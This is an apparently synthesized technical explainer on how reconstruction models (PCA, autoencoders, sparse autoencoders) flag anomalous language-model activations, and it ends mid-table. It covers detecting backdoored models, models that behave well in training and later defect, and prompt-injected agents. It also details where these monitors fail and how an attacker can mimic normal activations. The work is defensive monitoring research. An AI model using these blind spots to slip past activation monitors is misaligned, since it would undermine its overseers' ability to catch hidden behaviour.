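# What reconstruction models treat as normal when they screen neural network activations for anomalies

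## How a reconstruction model becomes an anomaly detector

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers called an activation. An anomaly detector can learn what activations look like when the network behaves normally, then flag inputs that produce different ones. One kind of detector uses a reconstruction model, a second model that passes an activation through a bottleneck, adds noise to it or applies an invertible map, and then outputs an approximation of the original. Engineers train this model only on activations from normal inputs. They expect it to reproduce normal activations almost exactly and abnormal ones less accurately, so they can use the size of the reconstruction error to flag anomalies.

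Each kind of reconstruction model assumes something about the shape of normal activations, and that assumption largely determines which anomalies it misses. Principal component analysis (PCA) and ordinary autoencoders compress the activation into a vector with fewer entries. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses a probabilistic intermediate code and is penalized when that code strays from a fixed distribution. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that maps activations to a simple distribution, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that PCA and sparse autoencoders "rely on strong structural assumptions", and they trained a diffusion model on one billion activations as an alternative.

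### Activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, which split input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. Each layer then reads from that vector through a linear projection and adds its output back. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

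All layers communicate through the residual stream, so it is a natural place for a monitor. If a late layer uses something an early layer detected in the prompt, that information must pass through the stream. The signal may be faint, though, because different layers can store information in different subspaces, and any one item may occupy only a few of the stream's thousands of directions.

The individual entries of the vector also have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behaviour. A detector that checked each entry for unusual values would therefore be checking arbitrary directions, so most methods use distances, or directions learned from data.

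### The aim: catching unusual processing

In November 2022 Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed detecting when a model makes a familiar prediction for a new reason, a more ambitious goal than spotting odd inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what cameras will see in a vault holding a diamond. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model has worked out internally.) In a set of known cases, the model predicts a diamond on camera, always because the diamond is still there. If a robber swaps the diamond for a good fake between two video frames, the model again correctly predicts a diamond on camera, but for a different reason. Christiano suggested finding an explanation for the prediction on the known cases, then testing whether it also covers the new one.

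Mechanistic anomaly detection is the task of deciding whether a network's output came from unusual internal processing. It differs from ordinary outlier detection because an input can look unusual without being processed unusually, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a question in a rare language might be an outlier that the model still processes normally. An everyday request containing a secret trigger phrase might not look like an outlier, but the phrase could still cause unusual processing.

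There is not yet an agreed formal definition of "unusual internal processing". Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, suggest that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. A detector built on activations instead measures whether the network's internal state is unusual, on the assumption that an unusual mechanism produces an unusual state. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction for sparse dictionary methods. These methods identify the active entries of a code, not the active mechanisms, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms.

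The stand-in can raise false alarms, because a harmless but rare topic can produce an unusual state. It can also miss attacks. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, stress that an attacker can produce harmful behaviour while imitating normal activations. Even so, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports that none of the several methods it tried that examine mechanisms more directly consistently outperformed baselines that use activations alone. ARC now describes a different pipeline, which detects structure during training and uses it in an estimator of the model's behaviour.

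Researchers mostly measure progress using backdoors, because they need anomalies whose cause they know. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, Keenan and colleagues trained a language model that answers normally unless the prompt contains a certain tag, in which case it replies with a hostile phrase. ARC recommended backdoors as a test case because they put two clearly different mechanisms into one model, which makes it easy to tell whether a method works. The detector only has to recognise a triggered input when given one, which ARC expected to be "radically easier" than determining whether a model has a backdoor without such an input.

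It is uncertain how well methods that detect backdoors would detect the case that worries safety researchers most, a model that behaves well during training for strategic reasons and later stops. A backdoored model is explicitly trained to misbehave on the trigger, while this model would never have practised the bad behaviour. Jenner and colleagues raise this difference and ask for better proxies.

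### Building the detector

Building the detector starts with a trusted set, meaning inputs on which the network is known to behave normally. As Keenan and colleagues note, one has to trust the mechanisms behind the outputs as well as the outputs themselves, and such a set can be hard to obtain.

The trusted set also needs variety, or the detector will learn to flag whatever the set leaves out. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran into this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They worked with models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions a character called Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. Every normal example in the original data contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by recognizing the name. The researchers replaced the two names with sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like ones. The trusted set then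 held easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set held hard questions with the twelve remaining names of each kind. Detection became harder on most tasks, which suggests that the earlier scores had partly measured name recognition.

The engineer next chooses one or more layers, runs the trusted inputs through the network and stores the activations at those layers. A layer near the input may come before the computation of interest, and one near the output may come after another layer has removed the relevant information from the residual stream. Johnston and colleagues fitted a separate detector at each layer and also combined the scores across layers. A prompt yields an activation for every token, so the engineer also chooses whether to score the last one, their average or all of them.

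Then the engineer fits the reconstruction model. An encoder g turns an activation x with n entries into a code z = g(x), and a decoder h turns the code back into an activation x̂ = h(z). Training adjusts both to make the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² small on average over the trusted set. The model's range is the set of all points the decoder can output.

In some variants, the activation to be matched is not an input to the second model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a full transformer, the reference model, on benign prompts until its activations agree with those of the suspect model. The loss is the squared difference between the two models' activations, summed over layers. Because the training prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, the reference model gets no training signal on it. The mismatch should therefore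 be close to zero on benign prompts and large where the hidden behaviour runs.

The last two steps are to choose an anomaly score s(x), which is higher for less normal activations, and a threshold τ above which the detector flags an input. A simple rule, which Keenan and colleagues mention, is to set τ so that the detector flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, say 5%. The reconstruction model should not have been trained on these inputs, because it will usually reconstruct its training examples better than new ones.

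In what Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, a detector learns only from the trusted set, while in the offline setting it may also learn from the unlabelled inputs it has to judge. Offline detection tends to do better, and EleutherAI likewise got better results scoring whole batches than scoring inputs one at a time. This is probably because anomalies with the same cause resemble one another and so form a visible cluster. But the operator must wait for the batch, so offline detection suits situations where a few failures are tolerable and the operator can improve the filter over time. Only online detection helps if the first failure could be a disaster.

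### Three scores and what they measure

A single fitted reconstruction model can supply several anomaly scores, which measure different things. Reconstruction error measures how far the activation lies from the model's range. Distance or density in the code measures whether the activation corresponds to a usual part of that range. The probability density of the activation measures how often normal use produces nearby vectors.

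For example, suppose activation vectors have two entries, which are nearly equal on the trusted set. The points scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and only 0.1 across it. A model that compresses each vector to one number will keep the position along the diagonal and discard the rest, so its range is the diagonal line.

The Mahalanobis distance, the standard baseline in this field, can serve as a measure of density. It is an activation's distance from the trusted mean, with each direction measured in units of its normal spread. For an activation x, trusted mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is the square root of (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ). If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a larger Mahalanobis distance always means a lower density.

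| Activation | Reconstruction error | Code distance (in standard deviations) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), ordinary | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (50, 50), far along the diagonal | 0 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| (3, −3), off the diagonal | 18 | 0 | 42.4 |

The point (50, 50) is highly abnormal, yet the model reconstructs it perfectly. The point (3, −3) has an average code because the encoder discards the component that makes it abnormal. Mahalanobis distance detects both because, in this linear case, its square equals the squared code distance plus the reconstruction error divided by the normal variance across the diagonal (here 0.01). PCA users can therefore get most of the benefit of Mahalanobis distance by adding the two scores, scaled this way.

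Density can also mislead when the assumed distribution fits the trusted activations poorly. If the trusted activations form two separate clusters, at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), their mean is the origin. The origin then gets a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no trusted activation lies near it.

Reconstruction error can't serve as an anomaly score for a normalizing flow, because the map is invertible and returns every activation exactly, normal or not. The user has to choose between the density of the activation and the distance of its code. Johnston and colleagues tried both on the same flow and got clearly different results. A report that "a flow" or "an autoencoder" detected some anomaly is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which score the detector used.

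### The acceptance region

A score s(x) and a threshold τ define an acceptance region, which contains every possible activation with s(x) ≤ τ, including any that never occur in normal use. An anomaly inside this region is a false negative. In the example above, the region is an endless strip along the diagonal for reconstruction error, an endless strip across the diagonal for code distance, and an ellipse around the trusted points for Mahalanobis distance. All three regions can contain nearly all trusted activations, so a test on normal data would show little difference between them.

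The training loss is an average over trusted activations only, so training does little to control how the model reconstructs other points. That depends on the model's architecture and, to some extent, on accidents of training. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that, for PCA and linear autoencoders, there are points with zero reconstruction error at any distance from the normal data.

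They found that how well a nonlinear autoencoder reconstructs inputs outside its training data depends on its activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, the network can become linear outside the data and continue to reconstruct well there. Autoencoders with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, did this less. Two detectors could therefore fit the same trusted set equally well and still accept quite different anomalies.

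The Mahalanobis baseline has a similar problem in high dimensions. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models that Johnston and colleagues tested, has 4,096 entries. A thousand trusted activations span at most 999 directions around their mean, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. One remedy is to keep only the directions in which the trusted data vary, as Johnston and colleagues did for a related likelihood score. The detector then ignores the more than 3,000 discarded directions, however far an activation deviates along them. Another remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, which makes the detector most sensitive to those same directions. Neither choice comes from the data, but the choice determines whether an anomaly confined to those directions can trigger an alarm.

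### Thresholds and base rates

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a deployed detector does need one. AUROC also averages over all pairs of anomalous and normal cases, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about the highest-scoring normal cases.

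*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows how large the gap can be. Gao tested monitors that read a language-model agent's activations and predict whether it will follow instructions that an attacker has planted in its tool results. The monitors were classifiers trained with labels, but thresholds work the same way for reconstruction models. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, yet it caught none of 38 cases at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%. For other monitors in the same experiment, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%, because the test cases did not resemble the calibration cases closely enough. The sample was small, below the 40-case minimum Gao had set in advance, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

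Repeated checks increase the chance of a false alarm. If a detector examines ten activations per task, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of normal tasks will raise at least one flag. Activations at neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the true rate for a detector that scores every token could be well below what this calculation gives. It is safer to calibrate on whole prompts or tasks, using the highest score in each.

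Calibration also requires enough normal cases to bound the false-alarm rate. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent normal cases. The threshold will be too low if all m scores fall below the true 95th percentile, which happens with probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability first drops below 5% at m = 59, so Gao gives 59 as the minimum number of normal cases for certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives 299 for a 1% rate.

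Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be far too high. If a service handles a million prompts a day and 10 are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal prompts will flag 9 anomalies and about 10,000 normal prompts. Only about one flag in 1,100 is a real anomaly. Catching all 10 anomalies would barely improve that ratio, because the detector would still flag about 10,000 normal prompts.

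Axelsson described this problem in computer security in 2000, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers about two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor, and expected staff who face mostly false alarms to soon ignore all alarms.

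For the service with a million prompts, half of the flags would be real anomalies if the false-alarm rate fell to about 9 in a million and the detector still caught 90% of anomalies. A stricter threshold makes catching that many less likely. Certifying that false-alarm rate by the formula above takes roughly 333,000 independent normal prompts. A sample of that size from ordinary traffic would contain about three anomalies if 10 prompts per million are anomalous. If the detector works, those three will have the highest scores, so a threshold set at the top of the sample would be above them.

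A more realistic use of an activation detector that needs little compute is as a first filter. Keenan and colleagues envisage running it with a low threshold and passing the prompts it flags to a slower method that needs more compute. In the example, the filter misses one anomaly in ten but cuts a million prompts to about 10,000, so the second method can use a hundred times as much compute per prompt for the same total.

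## Dense models: principal components and ordinary autoencoders

PCA and ordinary autoencoders are dense models, meaning every entry of the code helps rebuild every activation. Both rely on normal activations lying near a surface with far fewer dimensions than an activation has entries. The surface is flat in PCA but can be curved in an autoencoder with nonlinear layers.

### The PCA detector

To fit a PCA detector, an engineer computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the trusted activations, then finds the eigenvectors of Σ. These are perpendicular directions, and λᵢ is the variance of the trusted activations along direction i. The engineer uses the d directions with the largest variance as the columns of a matrix V. The detector encodes an activation x as the code z = Vᵀ(x − μ) and reconstructs it as x̂ = μ + Vz. No other d-dimensional flat surface gives a smaller average squared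 error on the trusted set.

Write cᵢ for an activation's deviation from the mean along direction i. The reconstruction keeps c₁ to c_d exactly and sets the others to zero, so the reconstruction error is the sum of cᵢ² over the discarded directions. The squared Mahalanobis distance covers both sets of directions:

D² = (sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ over kept directions) + (sum of cᵢ²/λᵢ over discarded directions)

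Reconstruction error therefore leaves out the left-hand bracket and includes the deviations in the right-hand bracket without dividing them by their variances.

Suppose activations have three entries, with variances of 9, 1 and 0.01 along the three principal directions, and the detector keeps the first two directions. A deviation of 0.5 along the third direction gives a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25. If the trusted activations are Gaussian, the threshold that flags 5% of them is about 0.04, so the detector catches this anomaly. A deviation of 30 along the first direction is ten standard deviations, with a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100, but its reconstruction error is 0, so no threshold on that error will flag it.

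The missing division matters when the discarded directions have different variances. If the detector keeps only the first direction, normal variation along the second raises the 5% threshold to about 3.9. The deviation of 0.5 along the third direction, with an error of 0.25, now passes even though it is five standard deviations from the mean. Engineers often choose d as the smallest number of directions that retains a set share of the variance. Here one direction retains 90% and two retain 99.9%, so the chosen share determines whether the detector catches this anomaly.

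### Perfect reconstruction at any distance

The deviation of 30 passes because the range of a PCA model extends to infinity. The general result from Bouman and Heskes, that zero error is possible at any distance from the data, has a short proof. Let x be a trusted activation with reconstruction p, and let a = p + Vc, where c is any vector with d entries. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix and the model reconstructs a exactly, with zero error, for every c. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from x to a is ‖x − p‖² + ‖c‖², which grows without limit as c gets longer. Starting from a trusted activation whose reconstruction lies on the outer edge of the cloud and moving outwards gives points far from every trusted activation at once.

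The proof carries over to linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder are each a matrix multiplication. A fully trained one has the code z = CVᵀ(x − μ) and the reconstruction x̂ = μ + VC⁻¹z, where C is some invertible matrix. C cancels out, which leaves the PCA reconstruction and the same infinite range. Training does not determine C, however, so Euclidean distance in the code can change from one training run to the next. Mahalanobis distance in the code is the same for every C.

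Bouman and Heskes start their analysis of ReLU networks with normal points that all lie on a stretch of the diagonal (1, 1). An autoencoder with a single ReLU unit can reconstruct these points perfectly if its bias is large enough to keep the unit on for all of them. The unit then stays on for points much further along the diagonal, so the network reconstructs those perfectly too. They suggest that larger networks become linear outside the data because no units switch on or off beyond its edge. If the encoder and decoder don't match exactly in this linear region, the error eventually rises.

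They then trained small autoencoders to compress synthetic two-dimensional points to one number each. With ReLU units and a single Gaussian cluster, the reconstruction error was lower in an area well outside the data than in much of the area the normal points occupied. On a banana-shaped data set, the region of low error continued in a straight line past the ends of the banana.

Autoencoders can also reconstruct points between clusters too well. With two Gaussian clusters, the ReLU autoencoder reconstructed an area between them well, probably because some units had barely moved from their initial values. A sigmoid autoencoder avoided the problem outside the data, but its error in a band between the clusters was lower than for many normal points.

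The same thing happened with images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded a grid of codes into images and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each. One image that resembled none of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for a normal image was 1.61. The blend's code lies where the two classes meet, so a Mahalanobis distance computed on the codes would probably miss it too.

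These anomalies came from the decoder, so the experiment does not show how often natural anomalies get such low scores. The failures also depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some appeared in one pass through the training data and vanished in the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for such points before relying on a detector, and they suggest gradient-based optimization for larger codes. The search requires no real anomalies, but it does require some human judgement, because one suspicious region in the 0-and-1 model contained ordinary 1s written at a slant.

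### The identity shortcut and the size of the bottleneck

One explanation for these failures is that the autoencoder learns to copy its input. A perfect copier has zero error on every input, so it satisfies the training objective but can't detect anomalies. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls this the "identical shortcut". In its experiments, a single model covering many classes of object had a lower reconstruction error than separate models for each class, but was much worse at detecting anomalies.

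Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, reply that a small enough bottleneck makes copying impossible. They consider an autoencoder that uses one linear layer to compress a vector from D entries to d and another to expand it again. It copies every vector perfectly only if the product of its two weight matrices is the D × D identity matrix. This condition gives D² equations in 2Dd unknown weights, and they conclude that no solution exists if d is less than D/2. Comparing ranks gives a stronger result. The product has rank at most d and the identity has rank D, so the autoencoder cannot copy every vector if d is less than D.

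But an autoencoder will miss any anomaly it reconstructs well, even if it doesn't copy every input. The PCA proof above holds for any d, even 1. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that with d well below D/2, their autoencoders still reconstructed some abnormal regions. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digit experiments partly to rule out copying as the reason anomalies were reconstructed well.

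In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, a particle physics paper, the CMS Collaboration (2025) trained an autoencoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from events that produce top quarks. Each jet was a vector of eight measurements. The anomalies were jets that might appear if dark matter particles exist. The AUROC was close to 0.5 with a six-number code, and shrinking the code to as few as two numbers made little difference. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell back towards chance while the error on normal jets kept falling.

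Even so, the size of the code can matter a lot. On one set of chest X-rays, Cai and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.605 with 128 code entries, 0.729 with 4 and 0.665 with 1. On brain tumour scans, the best size was 32, with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.708 for 4 entries. They argue that the code should carry as much information as the normal data contain and no more, since spare capacity can describe anomalies. That size is hard to find. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of methods on medical images, notes that existing approaches still choose the best size using test results, which an engineer with only a trusted set doesn't have.

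The number of entries is also a poor measure of how much information a code carries, because a single real number can in principle hold any amount. Hanaoka, Nakao and colleagues (2026) limit the information directly in *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders*. They squash each code entry into the interval from 0 to 1 and add random noise, which provably limits how many bits reach the decoder. Their code has 32,768 entries, twice the number of pixels in the image, but at one noise setting it can carry at most about 65,000 bits, half the size of the raw image.

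In a version of the experiment without other safeguards, adding the noise raised the average AUROC over seven medical data sets from 0.590 to 0.805. So a wide code is not a problem if something else limits what passes through it. The best noise level differed between data sets, but results changed little near that level, so a rough choice may be good enough.

### Normalized autoencoders

A normalized autoencoder controls reconstruction away from the data more directly. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, turn the reconstruction error E(x) into a probability density:

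p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω

Here T is a constant called the temperature, and Ω is the integral of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Ω makes the total probability 1, but this only works if Ω is finite. For ordinary PCA, Ω is infinite because the error is zero over an infinite surface.

Training minimizes the average of E(x)/T on normal data plus log Ω. If the autoencoder reconstructs an empty region well, Ω gets larger and so does the loss. Computing Ω directly is infeasible for inputs with many entries, but its gradient is easier to estimate. Each training step lowers the error on normal data and raises it on samples drawn from the model's own density p. Samples tend to fall where the error is low, so they should keep landing in a well-reconstructed empty region until training has raised the error there.

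This works only if the samples reach such regions. The usual procedure starts at some point and repeatedly takes small steps towards lower error, adding random noise to each. If it starts from normal data and takes few steps, it stays too close to find distant regions of low error. Yoon and colleagues instead search for codes whose decoded outputs have low error, and start from those outputs.

They tested this by training on nine of the ten handwritten digits and treating the tenth as the anomaly. The average AUROC was 0.677 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.955 for the normalized one. Starting the samples from normal data gave only 0.679, so nearly all of the gain depended on where the samples started. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, the ordinary autoencoder scored 0.131 because it usually reconstructed the 1s better than the digits it had trained on. The normalized version scored 0.919.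 With small colour photographs as normal data and pictures of house numbers as anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.175 to 0.920.

A linear normalized autoencoder defines a Gaussian distribution, as probabilistic PCA does, though the two are derived differently. Yoon and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this distribution has the same covariance as the training data. The reconstruction error is then proportional to the squared Mahalanobis distance, so normalization makes it include deviations along high-variance directions, which ordinary PCA ignores.

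Training is much harder than for an ordinary autoencoder. The CMS Collaboration found that the training loss, which is the error on normal data minus the error on samples, could fall without limit as the error on the samples grew. Changing the loss to prevent this led to another failure. After about 4,000 passes through the data, the region of low error spread beyond the normal jets and the AUROC fell. The average errors on data and samples stayed equal as this happened, so they could not be used to decide when to stop training.

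The collaboration solved this by minimizing the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the normal data, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the data's distribution. Training became stable, and the Wasserstein distance was lowest when the AUROC was highest, so an engineer could tell when to stop without seeing any anomalies. Detection was as good as or better than with the earlier normalized autoencoders. It remained as good when every hidden layer was wider than the input, which removes the bottleneck.

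This approach may be hard to apply to language-model activations. Each jet had only eight entries, and computing the Wasserstein distance already took about 90% of the training time. The error in estimating the distance from n samples can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/k) for data with k dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples with 8 dimensions and 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ times as many with 4,096. The collaboration suggests replacing the Wasserstein distance with an average of distances along random one-dimensional projections, which avoids this growth in the number of samples needed.

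Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, tested whether the score measures density. On two-dimensional data with a known distribution, the learned and true log-densities had a correlation of 0.979. They also trained models on each of two kinds of jet, with the other kind as anomalies. When the more complex top-quark jets were the normal data, an ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.391 because it reconstructed the simpler jets well despite not being trained on them. Normalization raised the AUROC to 0.807.

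In the opposite direction, the AUROC rose only from 0.895 to 0.904, and performance at strict thresholds got worse. With the threshold set to catch 20% of anomalies, the ordinary autoencoder flagged about 1 normal jet in 107 and the normalized one about 1 in 75. Normalization seems most useful when the anomalies are simpler than the normal data. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms may want to test both versions.

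### Reconstruction error on network features

Most of these experiments reconstructed images or physical measurements, but the same methods work on a network's activations. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-Of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, applied PCA to the activations of image classifiers and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. They reported that this detected anomalies as well as the best existing methods did, with a fraction of the computation.

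Plain PCA did much worse in a larger test. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used ResNet50, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They fitted detectors to its activations just before the final layer, then tested them on four collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows the anomalies missed when the threshold is set to flag 5% of normal images.

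| Detector | Average AUROC | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 87% |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0.575 | 84% |
| PCA after scaling activations to length 1 | 0.839 | 58% |
| Kernel PCA after the same scaling | 0.910 | 38% |

Most of the improvement came from scaling every activation to length 1 before fitting PCA. Fang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images produced activations of a different typical length, so subtracting the normal mean did not centre them properly. Scaling may also help because unfamiliar inputs can produce smaller activations, an earlier proposal that Bouman and Heskes mention. Halving every deviation from the mean cuts the squared error to a quarter, so a small activation can get a low score even if its direction is unusual.

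Scaling also discards the activation's length. The points (1, 1) and (50, 50) become identical, so a detector that uses only scaled activations can't flag an anomaly that differs from normal only in length. A separate score for length would be easy to add.

Kernel PCA applies a nonlinear map to the activations and then runs PCA on the result, so the boundary of the acceptance region can be curved. Fang and colleagues used a map based on distances to 2,048 normal examples. The AUROC was 0.910 when they chose examples that the classifier was unsure about and 0.872 when they chose at random. Without the scaling to length 1, the same kind of map scored 0.354. The AUROC also varied by layer, from 0.679 in the first of the network's four successive blocks to 0.683, 0.805 and 0.910 in the next three.

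The ranking changed on a vision transformer, an image classifier built on the same architecture as language models. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.907, and the better of two kernel PCA versions had 0.889. A detector's results on one network are therefore weak evidence about how it will do on another. Mahalanobis distance is worth including in any comparison, even after it has failed badly elsewhere.

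An engineer who has examples of anomalies can use them to build the detector. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fits one subspace to normal activations and another to known outliers. Its score compares the two reconstruction errors, so an activation looks abnormal if the outlier subspace reconstructs it better. An anomaly unlike either group may have large errors in both subspaces, which partly cancel in the comparison. The method also retrains the classifier to push the two groups apart. This is a drawback when monitoring a suspect model, because retraining could alter the behaviour the detector is supposed to find.

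## Sparse autoencoders

A PCA detector describes every activation with the same few directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has many more directions, usually several times as many as the activation has entries, but uses only a few of them for each activation. This design is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a language model represents each concept as its own direction and adds the directions of the concepts present. Under this hypothesis, a model can store more concepts than its activations have entries, as long as few are present at once.

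### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, v = Wᵀx + b, which gives one number for each feature. A nonlinear function g then sets most of these numbers to zero, leaving the code z = g(v). The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction of its feature, then adds up the results and a constant vector c, x̂ = Dz + c. The columns of D are the feature directions, which together make up the dictionary.

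Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z). The penalty R(z) is usually the sum of the code entries or the number of entries above zero, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 65,536 features for the 4,096-entry activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Because this code is much wider than the input, the bottleneck is the limit on active features rather than the size of the code.

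### Three encoders and their assumptions

SAEs differ mainly in the function g. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the three most popular choices amount to projections, which replace v with the closest point in some set. The table shows what each does to the same four numbers.

| Encoder | Set it projects onto | Code for v = (3, 2, 0.5, −1) | Assumption about concepts |
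|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Codes with no negative entries | (3, 2, 0.5, 0) | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | The ReLU set, combined with the corners of a cube | (3, 2, 0, 0) | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK, k = 1 | Codes with no negative entries and at most k positive ones | (3, 0, 0, 0) | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

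JumpReLU combines two projections. The first maps to a corner of the unit cube, a list of 0s and 1s that records which features exceed their thresholds. The second is an ordinary ReLU, which gives the amount by which each of those features exceeds its threshold.

The assumptions follow from where each feature is active. A ReLU feature is active when its entry of Wᵀx + b is positive, so it is active for every activation x on one side of a flat boundary. It represents one concept cleanly only if that concept lies on that side and everything else lies on the other. A TopK feature's entry must also be among the k largest, so the feature is active in a set of pyramid-shaped regions and works best when concepts point in different directions.

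Real concepts can break both assumptions. If a model stores a quantity as the length of a vector in one direction, no flat boundary separates medium values from both small and large ones. Concepts also differ in how many dimensions they need. Truth may need only one, while the days of the week form a circle in two. ReLU and JumpReLU can use more features for a concept that needs more, but TopK always uses the same number, k.

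With a fixed k, a complicated but normal activation may need more than k features, which raises its error and may cause a false alarm. A simple activation needs fewer, so the SAE can use the spare features to rebuild part of an anomaly, which could hide it from the detector. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different SAEs are not interchangeable even when they are equally accurate and sparse. Their new encoder, which allows for curved boundaries and varying dimensions, recovered concepts that standard encoders missed.

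### Concepts that lie on curves

Language models store many concepts, including the days of the week, as curves or curved surfaces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found such shapes for colours, temperatures, ages and years in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use them.

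An SAE can represent a curve with a small, fixed group of features whose directions span the space around it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve.

ReLU and TopK SAEs can accept different anomalies. Suppose the normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and a ReLU SAE has four features pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). It reconstructs the circle perfectly, but it also reconstructs anomalies such as the centre and the point (6, 8), because nonnegative combinations of its features cover the whole plane. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and seven features spaced evenly around the circle accepts only points close to seven rays, so it flags more anomalies in the plane. However, it reconstructs normal points halfway between two features with a squared error of about 0.19.

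Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text to find out which solution real SAEs use. They kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations, then measured how many features each needed to rebuild a curve. These SAEs needed far more features than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. The features were partly local and partly redundant, a mixture the paper calls dilution. On the curve for years, for example, some features responded to a decade and others to the final digit.

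Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE represents a concept as a single object. Dilution can also cause false alarms. If the trusted set mentions only years after 1900, a prompt about the 1820s may activate features that no trusted input has activated, even though the model processes it as usual.

### What counts as normal, and how to score it

An SAE treats an activation as normal if it is a sum of a few learned directions, each with a positive weight. This is a stricter rule than PCA can express. Suppose activations have three entries and the trusted ones are multiples of either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0), with lengths between 1 and 5 and never a mixture of the two. PCA needs two directions to cover them, and it then accepts every mixture. The table shows the results for an SAE that has learned these two directions and uses the first two entries as its code.

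| Activation | Active features (ReLU) | Error (ReLU) | Error (TopK, k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0 |
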